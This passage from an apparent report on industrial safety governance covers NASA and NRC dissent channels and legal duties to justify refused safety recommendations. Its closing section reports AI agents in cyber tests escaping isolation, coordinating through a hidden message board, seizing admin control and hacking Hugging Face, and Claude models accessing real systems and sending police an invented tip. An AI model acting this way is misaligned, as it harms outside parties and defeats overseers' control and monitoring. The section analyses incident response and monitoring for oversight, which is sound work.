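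Anyone on a NASA project can also file a formal dissent. Where time allows, the two sides write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take it to the next level of both the management and technical authority chains, and the dissent can go as high as NASA's administrator. Managers and technical authorities should normally settle a disagreement before anyone acts. But NASA's rules allow a manager to "proceed at risk" before then if that seems best for the project, provided the next higher technical authority knows about it.

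Boeing's Starliner capsule severely tested these arrangements. In June 2024 it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and five of its thrusters failed as it approached. Over the summer NASA and Boeing argued about whether the crew should come home in the capsule, which Boeing thought was safe. On 24 August NASA decided to bring it back empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Those who doubted Starliner did not have to prove that its thrusters would fail, whereas Thiokol's engineers had been expected to prove that the booster seals would.

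NASA's own account of the flight, published in February 2026, is much less flattering. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that decision-making and leadership were more troubling than the hardware. Thrusters had failed on earlier flights without a crew, and investigations had often stopped before finding the underlying cause. NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced technical decisions, and the argument over the crew's return had become unprofessional. Objections did reach NASA's leaders, but only after the astronauts were in orbit, and the objectors suffered personally in ways that could discourage others from speaking up. It would have been better to insist on an explanation for the thruster failures before the crew boarded.

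The dispute over the Artemis II heat shield took place mostly outside these procedures. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, charred material had broken away from its heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it, and decided to fly four astronauts with the same kind of shield on a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a heat-shield specialist and former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after the Columbia accident, argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it.

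In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and other outside experts to question NASA's engineers, with two journalists in the room. The engineers showed tests of what would happen if whole blocks of the shield came off, and said the structure underneath would still protect the crew. This was a good answer because it did not depend on their explanation of the cracks being right. It satisfied Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had been sceptical, but not Camarda.

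The crew returned safely in April, but one safe flight alone proves almost nothing about who was right, since it rules out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 95%. The condition of the shield is better evidence, and NASA's first inspections found much less damage than after Artemis I. The review was more open than any before the Challenger or Columbia accidents. But Camarda had retired and had no right to a hearing. The administrator chose to give him one, weeks before the planned launch, when changing the shield would have meant a long delay.

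### Protecting the person who objects

These channels are of little use if people lose their jobs for using them. At American nuclear plants, the main protection is the NRC regulation 10 CFR 50.7, which bars licensees and their contractors from dismissing or otherwise penalising an employee for reporting a possible safety violation to the employer or the NRC, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about it. The NRC can fine the company or act against its licence, but it can't reinstate the employee. To get the job back, the employee has to complain within 180 days to the Department of Labor, which can also order back pay and damages.

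The rule applies after the harm is done, and employees can be afraid to speak even at a company that has never fired anyone for it. The NRC addressed this in a policy statement in May 1996, which asks every licensee to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns and managers deal with them promptly. The Millstone plant in Connecticut was a national scandal at the time. George Galatis, an engineer there, had spent years objecting that workers were moving a reactor's entire load of hot fuel into a storage pool in breach of the plant's licence, and *Time* magazine had put the story on its cover that March. In October the NRC ordered Millstone's owner to hire outsiders to monitor how it treated employees' concerns. All three reactors were shut down by then, and one never reopened.

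The legal remedy can be slow. Walter Tamosaitis received a settlement five years after losing his post, and few engineers could count on holding out that long. He managed research for a plant being built at Hanford, in Washington state, to turn waste from nuclear weapons production into glass. He warned that the waste might not mix properly in its tanks, where it could release explosive hydrogen or even start a nuclear chain reaction. In July 2010, just after he submitted a list of unresolved problems, he lost his post and was moved to a basement office with little to do. The site belongs to the Department of Energy, so 10 CFR 50.7 did not apply, but he could sue under the federal law behind that rule. In 2011 a federal safety board found that managers on the project had discouraged technical dissent. The following year the department stopped work on part of the plant because of the unresolved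 problems. His employer laid him off in 2013 and settled in 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting fault.

The NRC can act before retaliation is proven. In autumn 2026 it wrote to Holtec, which is trying to restart the Palisades plant in Michigan, about a "chilled work environment" in two departments. Employees in quality assurance and the supply chain were hesitant to use every available channel for raising concerns because they feared retaliation, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). The NRC found no violations and judged the site's overall environment to be sound. But fear in those departments could hide problems anywhere on the site, because quality assurance staff check everyone else's work and supply chain staff would notice a wrong part, like the seal in the oil leak example.

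Holtec had 30 days to produce a plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns. It held town hall meetings and put up posters, but these are unlikely to persuade anyone who expects to be punished for speaking up. The better part of the plan is a team of independent interviewers. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026) explains that site staff may not choose whom the team interviews, sit in on the interviews or change the findings. The interviews are due in December, a report in January and a second round of conversations in February.

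### Whether staff use and trust the channels

NRC staff have filed fewer than four differing professional opinions a year since 2008, in an agency that now has roughly 2,800 employees. The low number could mean that staff settle most disputes by talking, which the NRC prefers, or that they do not think filing is worth the trouble.

The NRC has had reason to suspect some distrust among its staff. In 2018 it completed a study of reprisal and the fear of it among staff who raise concerns. It cites that study, staff surveys and complaints from people who had used the process among its reasons for rewriting the rules in 2023. The inspector general's earlier *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* had recommended that managers define what they expected of the process and tell staff.

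General surveys show a similar pattern, although they do not cover dissent specifically. Lutz and Cole note that the NRC ranked first among medium-sized federal agencies as a place to work between 2007 and 2010, but 23rd of 26 in 2023. The current reforms came later, so they cannot have caused this fall. The workshop's support for the dissent channels is weak evidence of what ordinary staff think, because its participants and interviewees included five former commissioners and four former executive directors but only one person listed as an engineer.

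Arnie Gundersen, an engineer who advises a group opposed to restarting Palisades, told The National that more than half the people in the two departments there expected managers to fire them if they raised concerns. If he is right, counting the concerns those departments file would be almost meaningless. It would be more useful to survey employees on whether they had held back a safety concern in the past year, and why. The survey would also ask people who had used a channel for raising concerns whether they would do so again, and separate the answers of those who won from those who lost. People who lose tend to think less of the process, so if they would still file again, they probably regard it as fair.

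### Advice, delay and veto

An objector or independent reviewer can have the power to advise, delay or veto. If they can only advise, the manager has to listen but can carry on. If they can delay, the manager has to wait for a review. If they can veto, the manager cannot go ahead unless the reviewer agrees.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose managers propose 1,000 actions, of which 20 are unsafe. An independent reviewer objects to 16 of the unsafe actions and 98 of the 980 safe ones, so only 16 of the 114 objections, about one in seven, are correct. Suppose also that a second review upholds all the correct objections and rejects nine in ten of the mistaken ones.

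| Reviewer's power | Unsafe actions that go ahead | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that managers ignore | 20 | 0 |
| Delay for a second look | 4 | About 10 |
| Veto | 4 | 98 |

In this example, delay prevents as many unsafe actions as a veto and stops about a tenth as many safe ones. This result depends on the accuracy of the second look. If a quarter of the correct objections were wrongly dismissed at that stage, eight unsafe actions would go ahead instead of four. The policy also causes 114 delays, which would be a minor problem for a document but a ​serious one for a rocket with a short launch window.

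In practice, the NRC's differing professional opinion process mainly lets staff advise, because the disputed position normally stands during the review. Non-concurrence adds a short delay. NASA's technical authorities come closer to a veto when they refuse an exception to a requirement, though managers can appeal to the administrator. If dissenters could have delayed Challenger's launch even until that afternoon, its seals would probably have been warmer.

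Giving safety staff a full veto can weaken safety, although supporters argue that managers under pressure will override anything less, as they did at Thiokol. A line manager who expects someone else to stop anything dangerous may look less carefully, and may treat the absence of a veto as proof that the plan is safe. The licensee would still be legally responsible for the plant, but the person making the crucial decisions would control neither its staff nor its budget. The veto-holder would also become the obvious target for pressure, and it may be easier to appoint one compliant person than to silence a whole department.

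Stopping can also be dangerous. When Starliner was docked at the space station, NASA could bring the crew home in a capsule whose safety was in doubt or keep them in orbit for months with makeshift emergency arrangements. Vetoing the return would have meant choosing the longer stay. A veto makes more sense where everyone agrees in advance which state is safe and the losses from stopping are small compared with the possible harm. For this reason, licensed reactor operators can shut down a reactor without asking the plant manager, and many companies let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous.

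The power to stop work is useful only if someone uses it. In February 2026, sensors at Palisades detected raised levels of airborne radioactivity in a work area on two days. Conditions several times met the plant's own criteria for stopping work, but staff did not always tell the radiation protection manager or file the required reports, according to Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026). The NRC rated the violations as having very low safety significance, and the company said no worker came near the legal dose limit.

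## Legal duties to justify and report a refused recommendation

A company can lawfully refuse most of the safety recommendations it receives, but in some industries the law requires whoever refuses to record the reasons. These laws differ mainly in who can see the reasons. At most American chemical plants, they stay in the company's own files. California's refinery workers can read them, Britain's nuclear regulator receives them directly, and the US energy secretary must publish them.

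### The file

OSHA's process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It requires a process hazard analysis, in which a team of engineers and operators examines what could go wrong and whether the safeguards are good enough. The team usually makes recommendations. Paragraph (e)(5), quoted in a letter from OSHA (2020), requires the employer to resolve them "in a timely manner" and document how. The employer must keep that record for as long as the process exists, but can choose its format and doesn't have to send it to anyone.

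An employer can resolve a recommendation without carrying it out. Under an enforcement directive that OSHA issued in 1994, the employer could adopt the recommendation or "justifiably" decline it. A consultancy paper, Primatech's *Regulatory Requirements for PHA Recommendations* (2018), quotes the four grounds for declining. The employer needed written evidence for at least one of them:

- The analysis behind the recommendation contains material factual errors.
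- The recommendation is not necessary to protect the health and safety of the employer's own workers or its contractors' workers.
- Another measure would give sufficient protection.
- The recommendation is infeasible.

OSHA's job is to protect workers, so an employer could decline a recommended water curtain without breaking OSHA's rule if it would protect only nearby houses from a gas cloud. The list of grounds for declining also doesn't specify whether high cost alone makes a recommendation infeasible.

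OSHA replaced the 1994 directive in January 2024. Paradies (2024) quotes the new passage on accident investigations, under which an employer may still justifiably decline a recommendation. AIHA's *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024) points out that the new directive is not a regulation. The old one was not a regulation either, so the grounds for declining are OSHA's interpretation of its standard, and an employer could ask a court to interpret it differently.

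A bigger gap is that paragraph (e)(5) covers only the hazard analysis team's recommendations. OSHA imposes similar duties for accident investigations and compliance audits. But an inspector who asks for a new pipe on his own initiative, as happened at Chevron's Richmond refinery, has no right to a written answer under these provisions.

### The workforce

California's stricter rule for refineries, written after the Richmond fire, took effect in October 2017. The text, which the California Department of Industrial Relations publishes, requires refineries to review how their equipment can corrode, crack or wear out. Recommendations from these reviews are handled in the same way as those from hazard analyses, so advice about a thinning pipe now goes through a formal process for getting a written answer.

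A refinery can reject a team's recommendation if the analysis contains material factual errors, if the recommendation has nothing to do with process safety, or if it is infeasible. The refinery cannot call a recommendation infeasible because of cost alone. It can substitute another safeguard only if it shows in writing that the substitute protects at least as well. OSHA's 1994 test was easier to meet because the alternative only had to be sufficient.

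The refinery must also send each rejection or change to the team members for comment, keep their written comments and then record a final decision. The file therefore contains any objections as well as the refusal. Before 2012, Chevron's planners had no such duty to consult the people whose requests they turned down.

California treats deferral almost as strictly as rejection. Work that needs no shutdown is generally due within 30 months, or 18 months if it follows an accident investigation or an audit. Work that needs a shutdown is due at the next scheduled turnaround. A refinery that will miss a deadline must show in writing that meeting it is infeasible, put interim safeguards in place, and give the affected employees its reasons and a new timetable. Under such a rule, each of the 11 deferrals at Davis-Besse would have needed a new explanation.

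Employees and their representatives can see all documents produced under the rule, including trade secrets, and the state regulator can get them on request. Workers can also report a hazard in writing, anonymously or not, and the refinery must answer within 30 days. But the refinery can require employees to sign a confidentiality agreement before they see the documents, so people living nearby may learn nothing.

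In 2019 the Western States Petroleum Association, an industry group, sued over the rule, arguing that it was unclear, unnecessary and in conflict with federal labour law. The settlement led to proposed amendments, which the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains. Most of them clarify or narrow the rule, but one would newly require teams that rank ways to reduce a hazard to record why they did not recommend other measures they had considered. The state held a hearing in January 2026, and its list of *Proposed Regulations* shows no adoption since then. Washington State also added a section on refineries to its process safety standard, effective from December 2024, according to JD Supra.

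### The regulator

Every licensed nuclear site in Britain operates under a standard set of conditions. Licence Condition 13 requires the operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including one or more who are independent of the operation. The committee can only advise. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which issues the licences, must approve the committee's terms of reference and can object to any member.

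The full condition appears in ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, last revised in March 2026. Within 14 days of each meeting, the operator must send ONR "a full and accurate record of all matters discussed", including any advice. If the operator intends to reject all or part of that advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. Because the duty begins when the operator intends to reject the advice, ONR may be able to step in before the decision has any effect. By contrast, the reasons in an OSHA file may go unread until after an accident.

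The duty to notify depends on what counts as advice. ONR defines advice as a point that the operator could not ignore without risking significant harm to nuclear safety, immediately or later, or a breach of the licence. The operator can reject lesser points without telling ONR. This spares ONR from dealing with trivial disagreements, but it also gives an operator a reason to treat awkward advice as a lesser point. The minutes are a good protection against that, because ONR receives them whether or not anyone labelled a remark as advice.

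The committee can consider only matters referred to it. ONR expects operators to refer their most safety-significant modifications, and a $250,000 job like the openings at Davis-Besse might not have qualified. The condition also gives the public no right to see the minutes or the reasons for a rejection.

### The public

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel programme to protect the people around chemical plants. Each plant sends the agency a risk management plan and updates it at least every five years, and the public can see most of it. Since 1996 the EPA has also required plants to write down why they declined a hazard team's recommendation, but the explanation stayed at the plant.

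In March 2024 the EPA decided to require plants to include some of these explanations in their plans. The duty covers declined recommendations about natural hazards, loss of power and the siting of the plant. Plants in the programme's strictest tier must also report declined recommendations about gaps between their equipment and current engineering codes. The agency wanted communities to know which remedies a plant had declined so that they could prepare better for emergencies. It also thought owners might improve safety if their neighbours were watching.

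Industry groups, including the American Chemistry Council and the US Chamber of Commerce, petitioned against the 2024 rule within two months, according to a reply from EPA (2024). In February 2026, under a new administration, the agency proposed to rescind the reporting duty along with much of the rest. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) gives these reasons for dropping it:

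- The plant has already documented its reasons, so reporting them duplicates work.
- No data show that refusals about floods, power, siting and codes matter more than other refusals.
- A long list of refusals could confuse and alarm people who don't know why the plant chose another course.
- Public pressure could push a plant to fix what worries its neighbours instead of what its experts consider most dangerous.
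- Hazard teams might stop calling their ideas recommendations, so that nobody has to explain a refusal to the agency.

The argument about duplication is weak, because reporting is meant to give the explanation to somebody outside the company. If the explanation already exists, sending it should also cost little. The EPA is right that the choice of hazards was odd. By its own figures, weather or another natural hazard played a part in about 4% of reportable accidents from 2004 to 2023, whereas 52% began with equipment failure. But this is as good a reason to widen the duty as to abolish it. The worry about public pressure is more reasonable, although the EPA accepts that informed neighbours can motivate a plant to become safer. The last of the five arguments is the most serious, because it concerns damage to the hazard analysis itself.

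The agency took comments until 10 April on its proposal, which National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts as its fourth to change the programme in ten years. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reported that the EPA expected to finish in late 2026. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2024 duty is still law. But plants do not have to comply with this part of it until 10 May 2028, according to a later Mondaq bulletin. If the EPA rescinds it before then, plants will never have had to file the reports.

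### Public answers to outside boards

Two other American laws cover recommendations from an independent government board. The board publishes each recommendation, so the official who receives it can't keep it secret.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board advises on safety at the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites, most of which the NRC does not regulate. The board cannot order the department to do anything. Instead, a federal statute, 42 U.S.C. 2286d, sets out a public exchange:

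1. The board sends the energy secretary a draft, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board publishes the final recommendation in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.
3. The secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with the board's permission, to accept or reject it in whole or in part, and must publish the answer.
4. If the secretary rejects any of it, the board either reaffirms or revises the recommendation.
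5. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report them to Congress.

The statute also requires the secretary to tell the president and Congress if he decides that a recommendation is impracticable because of the budget, which is a common way of refusing politely. If he accepts a recommendation, he must write a plan and normally carry it out within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

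The board has made roughly 60 formal recommendations since it began work in 1989, and energy secretaries have accepted most of them at least in part. But a secretary who accepts a recommendation has only promised to act on it. In 2011 the board found that managers at the Hanford waste plant were discouraging dissent. It recommended that the secretary take control of the problem, and he accepted within a month, though he disputed some of the findings. The contractor still laid off Walter Tamosaitis two years later.

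The NTSB, which investigated the collision near Reagan airport, relies on a simpler law, 49 U.S.C. 1135. The secretary of transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to an NTSB recommendation. The secretary must state whether the department will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for whatever it will adopt and detailed reasons for whatever it won't. The NTSB makes both the recommendation and the reply public. It also grades the replies, so readers can see which ones it considers unacceptable.

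This law binds the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, but not other recipients. After the Reagan airport collision, the recommendations to the FAA therefore came with a 90-day deadline, but those to the Army did not.

The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt more than 80% of its recommendations. The figure covers states, companies and other bodies as well as the department, so it can't show how much the duty to reply contributes. A change to a training manual also counts as much as a new safety system for every railway, and the figure does not reflect how long adoption took. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the NTSB recommended automatic controls to stop trains before they hit each other. The deadline for replying did not set a date for acting, and Congress required such controls on the main lines only in 2008, after a collision in California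 killed 25 people. The railways finished installing them in December 2020.

### One refusal under six rules

Suppose a site stores a chemical that catches fire if it gets warm. When the mains power fails, a diesel generator keeps the refrigeration running, but it stands on low ground beside a river. A hazard team recommends raising the generator by two metres, which would cost $2 million. The manager thinks a serious flood is unlikely and would rather spend the money elsewhere, so he refuses and buys sandbags. An engineer on the team believes the sandbags would hold for only a few hours.

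The table shows what would become known under each of the six rules if something similar happened. In the British case the advice comes from the nuclear safety committee, and in the last two from the outside board.

| Rule and place | What the person refusing has to explain | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA, chemical plant | Why sandbags are sufficient | The hazard team, and any inspector who asks for the file |
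| California, refinery | Why sandbags protect as well as a raised generator | The team, employees who ask, and the state on request |
| Licence Condition 13, British nuclear site | Why the operator intends to reject the advice | ONR, as soon as practicable |
| EPA's 2024 rule, chemical plant | Why the plant declined | The EPA and the public, when the plant next submits its plan |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, weapons site | Why the energy secretary refuses | Congress and the public, within months |
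| NTSB, air traffic control centre | Why the transportation secretary refuses | The NTSB within 90 days, then the public |

The manager's real reasons for refusing are that a flood is unlikely and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Neither is among OSHA's four grounds or California's three, though the earlier calculations of cost and probability showed that either could be sound. A manager who can't write down his real reason will look for a permitted ground that fits, and this one would argue that the sandbags are good enough. If the rule let him give his own estimate of the flood risk, the record might be more honest, and an engineer could check the estimate against a flood map.

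Of the six rules, only California's requires the company to keep the engineer's written objection with the refusal. The British committee's minutes would probably include the objection too, if somebody raised it there. The EPA would receive the manager's explanation but not the engineer's doubts, perhaps years later. The two boards would disclose something about the generator only if their own staff had noticed it, because neither law covers advice from a site's own engineers.

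Licence Condition 13 looks like the best of the six for preventing an accident, because a regulator with the power and expertise to intervene receives the reasons for a refusal early. Adding California's duty to record objections would improve it further. Publication does more for people who don't trust the regulator, or who need to know about the danger to plan for it.

### Paperwork and security

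Companies object that these duties take time that engineers could spend on safety. The EPA expects its 2026 proposal to save plants between $235 million and $242 million a year, according to *View Rule*, the agency's entry in the federal list of planned regulations. But that figure overstates the cost of these duties, because the proposal would also remove other expensive ones, such as studies of safer technology and some outside audits. California's estimate is too low. The state expects its refinery amendments to cost all 11 refineries a combined $21,260.80, but it counted only the updating of procedures and training materials, not the writing of the new explanations.

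Officials also need time to read the reports. If 10,000 plants each reported five refusals and an official spent ten minutes on each, the reading would take about 8,300 hours, or nearly five people working full-time for a year. A federal agency could staff that, but ten minutes is only enough to notice a missing or absurd reason. A regulator would do better to ask for fewer refusals and study them properly, as ONR does by limiting the duty to significant advice. Keeping all refusals in company files avoids this work, but then hardly anyone reads them. If inspectors visit one plant in thirty each year and read half the refusals there, they see fewer than 2% of the total.

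The security objection is that a list of refused safeguards could help an attacker by showing, for example, which plant has no backup generator or which tank lacks a second valve. JD Supra reported that members of a House of Representatives committee raised security concerns about the EPA's rule in January 2024, before it was final. The agency had also cited security when it removed earlier public information duties in 2019, according to its *Final Risk Management Program (RMP) Reconsideration Rule*.

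The security concern is valid for some details, but it justifies editing what the public sees, not withholding the reasons for a refusal from the regulator. Congress made a similar distinction for chemical plants in a 1999 law, which restricts access to the part of a plant's plan that describes how far a release could spread but leaves most of the rest open. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes recommendations about plants that handle plutonium and omits classified information. The EPA's 2026 reasons for dropping the duty to report refusals do not include security, although the agency cites it in arguing for other limits on public information.

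### Advisers who soften what they write

After an accident, a victim's lawyer can use a refused recommendation as evidence that the company knew about the danger. This gives the company a reason to discourage clear recommendations. Primatech advises hazard teams to write "Consider installing a relief valve" instead of "Install a relief valve", partly because the firmer wording could help prove negligence if the company never installs one.

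The consultancy also has better reasons for the advice. A hazard team is good at finding problems but may not have the time or skill to design the solution, and a new valve can create a hazard elsewhere. If the team is unsure, "consider" is the accurate word. The word causes trouble when a team is sure and uses it anyway. In the generator example, the manager could spend an afternoon thinking about raising the generator, decide against it and mark the recommendation as complete. He would not have declined the recommendation, so OSHA's rule would not require him to explain his decision and the EPA would have nothing to publish.

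Public reporting would probably make this worse, as the EPA fears. But Primatech gave its advice in 2018, six years before the agency adopted the reporting duty. At that time, companies kept their reasons for a refusal only in their own files, which lawyers can demand after an accident. Rescinding the duty would therefore leave much of the incentive in place.

One remedy is to make the explanations inadmissible in court. A federal law already bars lawyers from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. Similar protection for hazard analyses would let engineers write more freely, but it would deprive injured people of evidence. Courts also sometimes uncover facts that nobody else has found, as they did at TEPCO.

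It seems better for the duty to depend less on whether a team uses the word "recommendation". California's proposed amendment would require reasons whenever a team drops a measure it has studied, whatever the team calls it. A regulator could go further and require the plant to list, for every scenario that the team thinks could kill someone, the existing safeguards, any others proposed, and what it decided about each. A team could still leave an idea out altogether, but it could no longer avoid the duty by writing "consider" instead of "recommend".

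### Whether reporting prevents accidents

There is little direct evidence that any of these duties prevents accidents. The EPA says it has found no studies of the public using lists of declined recommendations to prepare for or prevent accidents. The California Department of Industrial Relations credits refineries with significant safety improvements since they began complying with its rule, but it gives no figures. The rule also changed so much else, from root cause investigations to workers' power to stop a job, that nobody could trace an improvement to the written reasons for refusals.

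The EPA argues that the older rules were working, citing a fall in reportable accidents from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023 (figures from Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements*). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall that large. But comparing two years doesn't show what caused the fall, or whether a further duty would have reduced accidents more.

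A duty to report refusals might prevent accidents without ever producing a detectable fall in the accident totals. If it prevented one accident in twenty, a total of 81 accidents a year would fall by about four, while chance alone typically moves it up or down by nine. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, analysts would need about 75 years of data before the change and 75 after it, with nothing else affecting the rate. If the duty prevented one accident in five, they would still need more than four years on each side. The lack of proof is therefore weak evidence that reporting doesn't work, but it is a good reason to limit the work the duty requires.

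A regulator could learn more about whether reporting helps by studying the refusals. It could require a random half of plants to report their refusals for three years and leave the other half under the old rule. Engineers from outside the companies would examine a sample from both groups, without knowing which plants had to report, and judge whether each refusal was reasonable. If reporting helps, they should find fewer unreasonable refusals at the plants that had to report. They would have to begin with the hazards each team found, not its list of recommendations, because a team that stopped making recommendations would also have fewer refusals.

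## Warning signs inside AI companies

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI is a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. These agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some got stuck, searched for the answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

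The break-in began about six weeks after an OpenAI team first saw agents reaching the internet against the rules, and two weeks after a security alert about the same test.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards so it could measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolated computers to contain them. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

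| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff knew and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on a shared internal service, asking others for a missing file; a message board grew from such notes | Apparently nothing |
| About 26 May | Some reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Some scanned the research network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
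| 4–5 July | Heavy activity brought the shared service down | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control, and rebuilt the service with tighter access |
| 7–8 July | They regained internet access and started a new message board | Staff had resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 19–20 July | They took over part of OpenAI's research systems, which set off another alert | Staff stopped the test and linked it to the break-in |

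OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts how OpenAI then discovered that its own agents were responsible.

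### Who knew what

At least two groups knew about the message board before the July outage. The team that saw it in late May also knew that agents had reached the internet. A month later, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced suspicious activity to agents that were using the board to move through the network. But the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know about the board or what the agents' messages to each other meant.

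Those leaders dealt with a security hole in one piece of software, which their staff closed. This was like fixing the oil leak in the earlier example without asking why the seal had failed. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart and had a new board that afternoon.

The advice of 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so signs of hacking could look like the test working as intended. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, an omission that *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misjudged the danger or had already seen dozens of similar false alarms. There is no public sign that a manager refused a recommendation to stop the test, so from the outside this appears to be a failure to connect the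 signs, as at Davis-Besse.

OpenAI judged itself slightly differently in two documents from the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

In another case, which it described in July, OpenAI showed it could act on a warning by taking a misbehaving internal model offline and building new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi credited the company for this but doubted that monitoring and patching would work for long.

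### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI also changed how it uses monitors that read a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. The company had such monitors before the incident, but they did not cover these tests. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the break-in, uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff had already received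 an alert two weeks before the break-in and needed a better rule for what to do next.

Under OpenAI's new rule, the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to launch. On 27 June the responders had established that the alert was real, so if it counted as severe enough, they should have paused the test under this rule.

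Much therefore depends on how OpenAI defines "severe". In August it was still developing a severity scale that would include attempts to get past restrictions and unauthorised coordination between agents. It also planned to specify which teams must respond, who can pause a test and who can approve restarting it. Control over restarting matters as much as the power to stop, because the restart on 7 July gave the agents a second opportunity.

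The rule will also produce false alarms. Suppose monitors read 200,000 runs (attempts at a single task) a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on 1 in every 100,000. Staff would get two false alerts a day. Even if they cleared three-quarters of them in time, they would still have to pause something every other day on average. That is tolerable if a pause stops one run, but if it stops a whole training programme, managers will be tempted to redefine "severe" so that fewer alerts qualify.

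### A first catalogue of precursors

In May 2026, before the break-in, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of 44 lesser incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The scores are ranks, not probabilities like the NRC's precursor scores.

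The catalogue is useful for studying what agents do, but not for estimating how often they do it. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts to cheat. Another 21 come from documents that the developer Anthropic published about its Claude models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Ranking companies by their number of cases would make Anthropic look worst, largely because it has published the most.

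In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not be on the list. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept secret. It also used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to score the cases within each tier, and seven of the cases are about that model. Rescoring them with another company's model would be an easy check.

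After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to commission independently led investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, access to investigate how its models had behaved.

### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access.

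The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a batch that the search had missed. SecurityWeek reports that this batch included a record of a fourth break-in, from January. The record had existed for about seven months before anyone at the company recognised the break-in.

In October Anthropic disclosed a set of milder cases, mostly of models working around an obstacle when they should have stopped. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes, among others, a model that ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation and another that submitted a real government form. A third, practising on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Claude sent the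 tip on 18 July, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, a delay that the police called unacceptable.

Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. It also tried its new blocking tools on the reported cases, and they stopped every one, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. Stopping those cases is a minimum requirement, since the company already knew what they looked like.

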